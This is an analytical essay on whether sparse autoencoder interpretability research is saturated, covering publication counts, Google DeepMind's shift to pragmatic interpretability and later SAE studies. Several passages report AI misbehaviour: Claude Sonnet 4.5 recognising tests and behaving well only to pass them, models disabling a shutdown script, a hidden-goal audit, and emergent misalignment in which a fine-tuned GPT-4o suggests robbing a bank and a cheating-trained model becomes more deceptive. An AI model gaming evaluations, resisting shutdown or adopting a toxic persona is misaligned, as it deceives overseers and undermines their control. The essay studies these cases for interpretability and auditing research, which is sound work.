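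People enter the crowded agenda partly because, like the funder in the first section, they judge it by its average return rather than its marginal return. Researchers can also benefit personally from work that adds little to the agenda. Someone who makes a discovery a month before a rival gets a paper and perhaps a job, even though the agenda would have had the discovery a month later anyway.

Imitation can also keep people joining an agenda. Suppose each researcher privately judges whether the agenda is promising, and is right two times in three. The first two researchers like it and join. The third dislikes it but sees that the others joined. Starting from even odds, two favourable judgements and one unfavourable one make it 2 to 1 that the agenda is promising, so the third joins. So does everyone afterwards, whatever they privately think. Economists call this an information cascade. A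 hundred entrants are then no better evidence than the first two, and when the first two agree, they are wrong one time in five. Real researchers also read each other's results, so the effect should be weaker, but few newcomers check an agenda's main claims before they start.

Finally, entry may get easier, as it did when Gemma Scope spared researchers from training their own SAEs. Suppose a researcher could produce one unit of results a month on some other agenda. A six-month SAE project is then worth starting only if it should yield at least six units. If ready-made SAEs cut the project to three months, it has to yield only three. More people will enter and the typical paper will contain less, but the least promising project anyone starts will still yield one unit a month. So papers can contain less even when the agenda isn't saturated.

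### What to count

No single count separates these explanations, so it is best to collect several:

| Count | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Whether activity is growing | The whole field may be growing just as fast |
| Share of all papers | Whether the agenda is gaining ground on others | Researchers may put a new label on old work |
| First-time authors | Whether growth comes from new people | Nearly everyone is new to a young agenda |
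| Mix of entrants | Whether people come from outside with problems of their own | Many newcomers may share one supervisor |

An agenda's first-time authors in a given year are the people who published on it that year and had no earlier paper inside its boundary. An analyst can then sort them by what they did before. The count means little without a baseline. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for computer science as a whole. In its data, about 309,000 people posted computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv in 2025, and two thirds of them had posted their first one after 2021. An agenda would therefore be typical if two thirds of its authors had arrived within four years.

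Even that comparison is unfair for SAEs. The first demonstration appeared in December 2022, so almost every author on the agenda was recently an entrant. The share of newcomers must start near 100% and then fall, whether or not the agenda is saturated. It would be better to compare SAEs with another agenda at the same age.

Li and colleagues also show that counting newcomers without counting leavers overstates growth. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted nothing in 2025, so the number of people arriving or returning was 57% larger than the net increase. New authors also published less, averaging 0.33 papers in 2025 when each paper was divided equally among its authors, compared with 0.99 for people active in both years. Teams have grown as well, from 2.6 authors per paper in 2010–2012 to 4.8 in 2023–2025, which raises the number of authors even if the number of papers stays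 the same.

Someone new to a topic may already be an experienced researcher. About three quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. An experienced researcher who leaves another field for an agenda gives up more than a student looking for a first project, so the researcher's choice is probably better evidence that the agenda is promising.

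It would help to know how many entrants publish on the agenda again. People who find it unproductive can leave after one paper, and high turnover would be a warning even while the total grows. But retention also depends on who helps newcomers. Li and colleagues found that first-time computer science authors with an established coauthor were 37% more likely to publish again within three years than those on teams made up entirely of newcomers. It is also too early to measure retention properly for SAEs, because only those who entered by 2023 have had about three years to return.

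### Growth in mechanistic interpretability

The best recent counts are for a broader field. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted its papers at five large AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), using keywords taken from titles and from the authors' own lists:

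| Year | Papers labelled mechanistic interpretability | All main-track papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of labelled papers rose 3.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the conferences grew by 38%. If the topic had kept the same share of conference papers, it would have had about 37 in 2025. Its share instead rose 2.7-fold, so the topic was still growing much faster than the conferences.

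It is unclear how much of this has to do with SAEs. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), places many other methods under the same label, including probing, tracing circuits, and swapping activations between two runs of a model to see which ones matter. Researchers were using probing long before anyone called it mechanistic. A count of labelled papers could therefore triple without any growth in SAE research. It could also miss SAE papers that use a different keyword.

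Researchers also copy each other's labels. *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts how academics who studied language models complained that the mechanistic interpretability community was reinventing their tools. As that community's energy and resources grew, many of them adopted its name to signal that they were part of the conversation. Some of the growth must therefore come from researchers who relabelled their work without changing it as much. It can't all be relabelling, because Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers with the older keyword "interpretability" also rose, to 4.4 times its 2022 level, while the total number of papers only slightly more than doubled.

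Counts from other databases show similar growth on a smaller scale. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and got 3 results for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They warn that such searches miss relevant papers that don't use the phrase, as well as the large share of the field's work that appears on blogs and forums, which academic databases don't cover. Searches of broader databases also return irrelevant papers. In PubMed, which covers medicine, most results were about mechanistic explanations of disease.

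### Counts for SAEs

The closest thing to a direct count of SAE papers is a table in the October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. It sorts their 138 studies by year and main topic. One study is from 2023, and the rest divide as follows:

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature methodology | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Dictionary design | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
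| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues say that the bottom row is not a growth curve. They selected studies to answer questions about method, mostly from 2024 onwards and from certain venues, so the totals partly reflect those choices. They stopped collecting studies on 12 October 2026, so the count for that year is incomplete. They also date studies by the version they cite, so Gao and colleagues' paper from June 2024 appears as a 2025 paper, and the 2025 study of random transformers by Heap and colleagues appears as a 2026 one. If just seven of the 2026 studies belonged in 2025, the rise between those two years would disappear.

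The mix of topics is more interesting than the total, though the same cautions apply. Speech and combinations of text with images or sound account for 10 of the 13 additional studies in 2026. Studies on all other topics rose only from 52 to 55, and those on dictionary design fell slightly. This could mean that researchers are running out of problems in text and moving to data where the old experiments count as new. It could also mean that SAEs are becoming a general tool. To tell which, one can check whether the new papers solve problems that speech and vision researchers already had or repeat the text experiments on different activations.

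Lamsiyah and colleagues also record whether each study builds its own dictionary or uses an existing one, and note that many studies that edit a model's behaviour or build a new system use an existing one. A rising share of papers using existing dictionaries would support the idea that free SAEs are bringing people into the field. It would not show whether those people find SAEs more useful than the alternatives or just easier to obtain.

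*Sparse Coding*, an entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's annual overview of the field, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on the agenda in 2025. The same reviewers give 30 to 60 in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), their entry on work that applies simpler tools, such as probes, directly to safety problems. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which agenda is larger. The reviewers say in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

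Their list of work on sparse coding is more informative about who is entering. It has 43 items, including some on transcoders and crosscoders. Neel Nanda coauthored 12 of the items and Nora Belrose another 5, so one or the other contributed to 40% of the listed work. Nanda's 12 items have nine different first authors, as one would expect if a senior researcher were supervising a series of newcomers.

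If so, counting the nine as separate decisions to enter would exaggerate the evidence, because one supervisor's opinion of SAEs may have influenced all of them. Training programmes that assign newcomers to mentors for a few months raise the same problem, since the number of projects on an agenda depends on how many places the programme funds and what its mentors want to supervise. Anyone counting entrants should record the supervisor or programme as well as the author, and check whether there is still growth when each supervisor or programme is counted only once.

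### Publication lag

Even an accurate count reflects topics that researchers chose some time ago. Li and colleagues point out that the submission deadline for ICLR falls in the year before the conference. Papers at ICLR 2025 count towards the 2025 total, but they were finished, at least in draft, during 2024, so Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025 could not have influenced their topics.

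Suppose a student reads an exciting SAE paper in December 2024, starts a project in January and submits it to ICLR that autumn. If the paper is accepted, it counts towards 2026, more than a year after the paper that inspired it. A rejection could add another six months or more. Entrant counts can therefore keep rising for one or two years after well-informed people have become pessimistic. Preprints are better to count than conference papers because they appear sooner, and applications to training programmes would be better still.

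The count for the most recent year can also be too low, because databases take time to add new papers. Li and colleagues ended one of their comparisons in 2023 for this reason. A dip in the latest year's count is weak evidence of a decline until someone repeats the search a year later.

### Evidence from other sciences

Some evidence suggests that size itself slows a field down. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most cited papers tended to stay on top, and new work had trouble getting published, read and cited unless it referred to papers that were already famous. New papers were also less likely to disrupt existing work, and the few that became highly cited did not build up attention gradually. One explanation is that readers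 with too many papers to follow rely on well-known ones.

If this is right, an extra researcher in a crowded field can lower the return on other people's work by making good papers harder to notice. But Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they can't rule out another explanation, that fields both settle on central ideas and publish more papers as they age. They also measure citations rather than useful results, and a stable set of classic papers might just mean that those papers are right. Their findings concern very large fields, whereas a diligent person can follow most of the work in an agenda with perhaps a hundred full-time researchers. The findings are therefore a reason to watch for crowding in SAE research, but they don't show that it has happened.

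Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how long growth can last. The amyloid hypothesis holds that the disease starts with a protein building up in the brain, and a 1992 paper launched the research programme based on it. *Cited references and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as two different knowledge representations* charts the number of papers the programme produced each year. That number grew exponentially for about a decade and then more steadily, and fell sharply only in the last few years of the data, around the time a prominent critic argued for rejecting the hypothesis. Citations per paper had been declining for longer, but that decline would have been hard to interpret because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. Scientists still disagree about the hypothesis, but whether or not it is right, the number of papers would have given a funder little warning in the first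 twenty years.

### How well growth predicts more growth

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether publication counts can at least predict themselves. They looked for topics that were about to take off, using four criteria:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its papers increased at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
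- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

These thresholds were set using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied to 223 topics as of 2022. A topic counted as having exploded if any year from 2023 to 2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022.

| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. That is twice the rate for all 223 topics, which was 13.5%. Of the 30 topics that exploded, 19 had been flagged, a recall of 63%. Many of the flagged topics that didn't explode, such as federated learning and contrastive learning, had been growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. The topics that exploded without being flagged included "interpretability", which was too old a keyword to meet the first criterion.

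Even the successes are less impressive than they sound, because the total number of papers at these conferences rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic whose papers tripled over that period increased its share by only about a third. There was also only one test, on one set of years, and Khanbayov and Kurban describe their method as a screening tool, not a forecast.

They nevertheless suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Even the low end would require the field to triple its 2025 output of 100 papers in two years. In their test, only 27% of flagged topics tripled, even over three years.

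They also advise researchers choosing a direction to pick recent topics that are growing at least 2.5-fold a year, have spread to several conferences and have clear founding papers. Anyone who follows this advice joins a topic largely because others have just joined it. If many people do, fast growth will cause more growth, and the flag will predict paper counts better without becoming a better guide to whether the research is worth doing.

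### How much weight to give the counts

A flag was 2.4 times as common among topics that exploded as among those that didn't (63% against 27%). A flag is therefore modest evidence about future paper counts, and it must be weaker evidence about future usefulness, which the study didn't measure. Growth in entrants alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether SAE research is saturated. A funder who was 50% confident that it is saturated might reasonably move a few percentage points, but the direction isn't obvious, because growth fits both a productive agenda and a crowded one.

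Counts of entrants are more useful as a measure of effort. Suppose an agenda goes from 50 researcher-years a year to 100, and its useful results go from 10 to 15. The agenda will feel livelier, but the extra 50 researcher-years brought only 5 more results, or 0.1 per researcher-year, compared with 0.2 before. Someone who noticed only the rising results would miss this decline, and so would someone who treated the new researchers as a sign of success rather than as added effort.

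The mix of entrants deserves somewhat more weight than the total number. It is decent evidence that an agenda still has something to offer when experienced people arrive from other fields with their own problems, have no supervisor in common, and come back for a second project. For SAEs, the available counts show more papers, a shift towards speech and images, and a large share of the work under a few supervisors. These counts are consistent with saturation in the original work on text, but they would look much the same if free SAEs had made the method easy enough for everyone to try.

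## Watching where leading groups move

A count of entrants gives a student starting a first project the same weight as a team that has spent two years on the method. The team knows far more, so its decision to stay or leave could be better evidence of whether the agenda is saturated than dozens of arrivals. But teams change direction for many reasons besides falling returns.

### Why a move may or may not be informative

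An experienced team knows things that outsiders can't see in its papers, such as which experiments failed and whether a modest gain took three weeks or nine months. Leaving the method would also mean giving up code, skills and a reputation tied to it, so the team is unlikely to leave over one disappointment.

However, a team may leave simply because it has found something better to work on. Suppose SAE research yields a steady 0.5 units of progress per researcher-year, and the best alternative rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because more capable models make new experiments possible. A sensible team will switch, even though the returns to SAE research haven't fallen.

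A leading group may also move away from SAEs because of comparative advantage. Only researchers inside an AI company can work with its most advanced models, but outsiders can study SAEs on open models almost as well as the company can, so it may leave SAEs to them even if the work is valuable. A team's goals can also change. If it comes to expect very powerful AI within five years, it will drop projects that need ten. Its employer may want work that helps with products. Researchers also follow fashion, so when a famous group leaves, others may leave just because it did.

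### Five questions about DeepMind's announcement

The answers to five questions help to separate these explanations. This is how they apply to the statement that Smith and colleagues published in March 2025 along with their results on harmful requests:

| Question | Google DeepMind, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| What did the group stop? | Basic research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term |
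| What does it continue? | Using SAEs as one tool among several, especially to explore puzzling behaviour |
| What reasons did it give? | Its own negative result, similar results on other tasks, and a shortage of clear successes |
| What would bring it back? | A particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the core problems of SAEs |
| Did other groups decide independently? | Hard to tell, since two of the three negative studies it cited had coauthors on the team |

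DeepMind therefore did not give up on SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They wanted researchers to spend much less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more time finding out why SAEs do badly on downstream tasks. They praised Matryoshka SAEs for making progress on a known defect, and suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

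They also speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. The large investment had made most sense when SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, and they now thought this unlikely. They were equally pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, so their verdict would have been the same if the agenda were defined to include those methods.

Calling a field over-invested in a method is a claim about how many people work on it, so the method can still be useful. The claim can also go out of date. If half the researchers leave, the next researcher-year on SAEs may become a good investment again. Whether the March 2025 statement still holds therefore depends partly on how many people have left since then. The available counts are weak, but they show no large departure.

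The team said that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones, so it could not say with confidence which problems future SAEs would still have. It predicted that SAE research would be less productive in the near term than the alternatives, but left open whether the method had reached its limit.

### How much the move adds to the published results

Smith and colleagues called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other teams' studies of probing, unlearning and steering also influenced them, as did the difficulty of finding tasks on which SAEs clearly beat baselines. Those studies are public, so anyone who has already weighed them should be careful not to count them again when a leading group reacts to them.

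Suppose the published results make it 4 to 1 that an agenda is saturated, which is a probability of 80%. A leading group then leaves. How much this adds depends on how likely the group was to leave in each case:

| What the group relied on | Chance of leaving if saturated | Chance of leaving if not | Odds after the move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
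| Private evidence too | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Unknown, but three times in four only published results | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |

In the first row, the group would have left because of the published results whether or not the agenda was saturated, so its departure adds no evidence. The 0.7 in the last row is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted three to one. A reader who treated the move as further evidence, as strong as all the published results, would reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

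The numbers are invented, but DeepMind's case seems closest to the last row. The team had worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and must have known things it didn't write down. But it published its main negative result and many smaller findings, so others could learn less from the move itself than if the team had kept those results private.

A leading group's decision to stay or leave is more informative when it goes against the published evidence. A group that leaves while results still look good may know about failures that others don't, and one that stays after a run of bad results may have promising unpublished results. DeepMind's move fit the published evidence, so it should not have surprised anyone who had read the studies.

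### The SAEs that DeepMind released afterwards

In December 2025, nine months after the announcement, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat-tuned version, with SAEs at three places in every layer. It also includes transcoders for every layer and some crosscoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the official release announcement, reports that the project required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date.

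In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, but said it hoped the collection would still be useful to others. McDougall, Conmy and four colleagues (2025), all of whom had signed the March statement, wrote in the technical paper that they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models behave and to trace computations across layers.

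The release fits the March statement, since the team had said it would keep SAEs as a tool. But building a tool is hard to separate from doing research on it. McDougall and colleagues had to invent a new way to initialise their multi-layer dictionaries, because simply combining latents from different layers produced duplicates. Unlike the original Gemma Scope, the release also lets other researchers check whether a result depends on the random seed, because it includes some SAEs trained from several seeds.

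The trillion parameters are also better evidence of DeepMind's computing power than of its priorities, because a large company can use a lot of computing power on a project while assigning only a few people to it. The release is evidence that DeepMind expected others to find SAEs useful, but only weak evidence that it expected much from improving them.

Google DeepMind may not keep supplying these collections of SAEs. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring SAEs, lists a May 2026 set for the newer Gemma 4 models and credits it to another organisation, Decode Research. If outsiders can take over supplying them, a leading group's departure does less damage to an agenda.

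### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

DeepMind's change of direction went beyond SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, discussed it in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", because Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda used to think the field had a small chance of achieving something enormously important, but had come to think it had a large chance of achieving something moderately important. He also thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

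In December, the team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The team would measure progress on concrete tasks with today's models, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only when those failed.

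Its main example came from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran, which made the model less aware that it was in a test. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

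The DeepMind team acknowledged that the subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubted this. They also said that their views came from many projects, not from this one. We can't judge how often simple methods win from a single case that a team picks because it illustrates the argument well.

One of the team's own studies is an example of starting with simple methods. Some models, told that they would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, disabled the shutdown script. The team read a model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the behaviour disappeared. They ended the investigation there, without using any specialised interpretability tools.

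The reasons the team gave in December were partly about SAEs and partly about better opportunities elsewhere. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and noted that SAEs still left substantial errors in their reconstructions. It also said that newer models showed more interesting behaviour to study, and that the strongest argument for the new approach was that it seemed to have more impact. The last two reasons would hold even if returns to SAE research had stayed the same.

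The team's one direct claim about marginal returns was that it is much easier to have a large impact by interpreting reasoning models than by working on SAEs. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of a model's activations. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve what he called "pretty mediocre metrics". He learned more once the team asked what SAEs could do. His conclusion matches Peng and colleagues' distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones.

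This doesn't sound like saturation, because the team's returns seem to have started low and risen when it measured progress differently. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had used tasks from the start. This fits faulty measurement, or an approach that never had returns, at least as well as saturation.

The team also cited comparative advantage as a reason. It picks projects that suit people who are good at working inside models and at testing explanations of strange behaviour. It denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, but this is weak evidence because a team under pressure would say the same. Several researchers outside AI companies had already argued for a similar approach, which is stronger evidence.

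### The critics and DeepMind's answers

Some critics think the new approach will discourage the most important discoveries. One commenter on the December post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The interpretability researcher David Bau responded to the post at a workshop that month with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which tells the story of a transformation in 17th-century Venetian glassmaking.

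The DeepMind team agreed that undirected research sometimes finds things that focused research would miss, and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how much. But they thought the field already did too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They recommended exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to test the findings, though they accepted that some kinds of research need longer.

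*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal opinion piece by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the fullest case for the original ambition. It compares understanding a model to using a debugger on a computer program. A programmer without a debugger has to run many small experiments and may hold a wrong assumption throughout, while a debugger can make several wrong assumptions obvious at once. The piece also argues that understanding should stay useful for longer, because a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on a different kind of AI, and nobody will know when to expect that.

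A commenter replied that no human could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. If the goal is only to give better-supported answers than before, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious.

The OpenAI researcher also described measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, to explain one simple behaviour of a model. OpenAI's newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is a real achievement, but on an easier problem, because OpenAI trained new models to be easier to understand, while the 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed.

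Judging research by task performance can also filter out methods that aim at understanding. Such a method takes extra work, such as training a dictionary and interpreting its latents, but is compared with methods that need neither. Suppose a probe detects some behaviour with 80% accuracy, while a new method starts at 60% and gains 5 points for each year of work. The new method needs four years to catch up, and a team that checks for results every few weeks will drop it long before then. If every team does this, the methods still in use will be the ones that quickly did well on tasks, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

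A method can also score well without providing much understanding. Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia lists as a new tool, use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. These descriptions could help a safety team catch bad behaviour, but they may include thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

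DeepMind answers that tasks can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal had to find it. A more modest test is to use an explanation to predict what will happen when someone changes the model or the prompt, and then check. These examples show that tasks don't have to be narrow benchmarks. Testing explanations this way also keeps researchers from believing one just because it is elegant.

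But the answer doesn't deal with methods that need years to become competitive. Even a well-designed task can also fail to test what it was meant to test. The DeepMind team admitted that some people found the hidden goal essentially through a clever search of the training data, where the suspicious documents were easy to recognise. And no task on today's models can confirm the claim Elhage and colleagues cared about most, that a model will never do certain things.

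Critics of task scores still need another way to notice when research has stalled. The OpenAI researcher accepts this and proposes stricter tests, such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and checking whether the model still works as well. Every method now scores zero on the strictest of these tests. When scores are low, marginal returns could still be high or low, but rising scores would count in favour of the ambitious agenda.

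### What other leading groups did

Anthropic extended SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, which use one dictionary to approximate the computation in many layers, so that a feature spread over several layers doesn't have to appear as a separate latent in each. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph that shows which latents influenced which others on the way to an output. The OpenAI researcher considers this another route to the ambitious goal, less rigorous than OpenAI's but usable on the largest models. Anthropic's team also uses much simpler methods when they work, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. McDougall and colleagues cited Anthropic's cross-layer work when they explained why Gemma Scope 2 includes multi-layer dictionaries.

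OpenAI, which had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, has recently worked on models with sparse connections. This partly revives the idea of building a more interpretable model from the start, which Bricken and colleagues had tried and dropped, and OpenAI's version gave useful results in small models. A leading group can therefore be right to drop one version of an approach even though another version would work. An OpenAI researcher lists a variant of SAEs among the promising ways to get the same benefits without training new models, so OpenAI's shift doesn't amount to rejecting dictionary learning.

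Goodfire, an interpretability company, has moved away from SAEs while keeping the ambitious goal. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire said the company had shifted towards studying the geometry of a model's internal representations. Researchers at Goodfire and the safety organisation Apollo Research have also worked on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a model's weights into understandable parts, whereas an SAE splits its activations. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. A company that sells interpretability has a commercial reason to be optimistic about it, so Goodfire's change of method is more informative than its continued belief in the goal.

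| Group | Plain SAEs | The goal of understanding whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stopped most basic research, but still builds and uses them | No longer its main aim |
| Anthropic | Extended them and still uses dictionary methods | Continues through attribution graphs |
| OpenAI | Put recent effort into sparse models | At least some researchers still pursue it |
| Goodfire | Shifted to other methods | Still pursues it |

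All four groups have looked beyond plain SAEs, but only DeepMind has clearly stopped treating the original goal as its main aim. Their moves are therefore stronger evidence that returns on plain SAEs are low than that the original goal is a dead end.

These four judgements are also not independent. Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who leads one of Anthropic's interpretability teams, commented on a draft of the OpenAI researcher's post, and Lindsey and Bau commented on a draft of DeepMind's. With the earlier correction for overlap and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the four moves count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6 independent ones. Conversation could easily have spread the doubts about plain SAEs between the groups, but it is less likely to explain why they still disagree about the larger goal after reading one another's arguments.

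## Checking the diagnosis against work after March 2025

In March 2025, someone who had read the negative results and seen Google DeepMind change direction could reasonably have concluded that SAE research was saturated. We can now check that diagnosis against about a year and a half of later work.

### What the two views predicted

If the agenda was saturated, we would expect few new uses of SAEs after March 2025 to beat a good simple method. We would also expect researchers to keep publishing small changes to the design, without getting much closer to a complete list of a model's features.

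Peng and colleagues argued the opposing view, that SAEs would succeed where people look for concepts they can't name in advance. They had two uses in mind, understanding language models (for example, by finding undesirable behaviours) and understanding the world through text (for example, by finding which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare). These uses need separate scores, because only the first has much to do with alignment.

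The saturation predictions are reconstructed, since DeepMind predicted only that SAE research would be less productive in the near term than the alternatives. Their wording could therefore be biased to fit what happened. The two views are also partly compatible, because SAEs could be good at discovery and still never produce a complete list.

### Finding out what is wrong with a model

The hidden-goal exercise described earlier, which Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025, is the best-known case of SAEs helping to find an unknown problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Nobody on the teams knew what the goal was, so they could not have trained a probe for it. But some people succeeded essentially by searching the training data, so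 the exercise shows that SAEs can help with such a task, not that the task required them.

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank. They produced many such models, each from about 6,000 examples in a field such as health, law or coding, and scored them on 44 prompts. To find out what had changed inside the models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

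1. They measured each latent's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after the bad training.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether behaviour improved.
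4. They read the texts on which the most effective latents were most active.

This left ten latents. The strongest was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others were related to sarcasm. They propose that the model had learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

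The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the coding examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

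Wang and colleagues also report that the change in this latent's activity perfectly separated their aligned models from their misaligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had ranked the latents by how much their activity rose in nine of the misaligned models. The 5% result and the cheating result are better evidence because they come from models that the ranking didn't use.

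It is harder to say whether a simpler method would have done as well. Wang and colleagues write that they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler approaches, but this is their impression of their own work, not a measurement. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction using the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models more aligned. Reading the models' written reasoning is even simpler, and a careful reader might have arrived at the persona explanation from that alone, since some of OpenAI's reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona after training on bad answers. The strongest argument for the SAE is therefore that it gave an early warning, and the obvious check is whether Soligo and colleagues' direction would also have become more active at 5% bad data.

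The researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could easily detect it, and the bad training was short and narrow. In one experiment they made the task harder by ranking the latents on the training data alone, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading all 100 might have noticed these four, but would not have known which latents affected the model's behaviour.

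### Why successful steering can mislead

Steering experiments like these show that editing a latent changes behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour through that latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues.

Suppose a model has three activations, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first activation differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The third is responsible for the whole difference.

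Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. Removing that component from A leaves (1, −1, 1) and lowers A's output to 0. The direction is also naturally active on A and not on B. It therefore passes the same kinds of test as the toxic persona latent, although it leaves out the one activation that matters.

This doesn't mean the toxic persona latent is an illusion. The problem hardly matters when the latent is used as an early warning, since a warning sign can be reliable without being part of the mechanism. But it matters a lot for claims that a model will never do something because a certain latent is inactive.

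### Finding hypotheses in text

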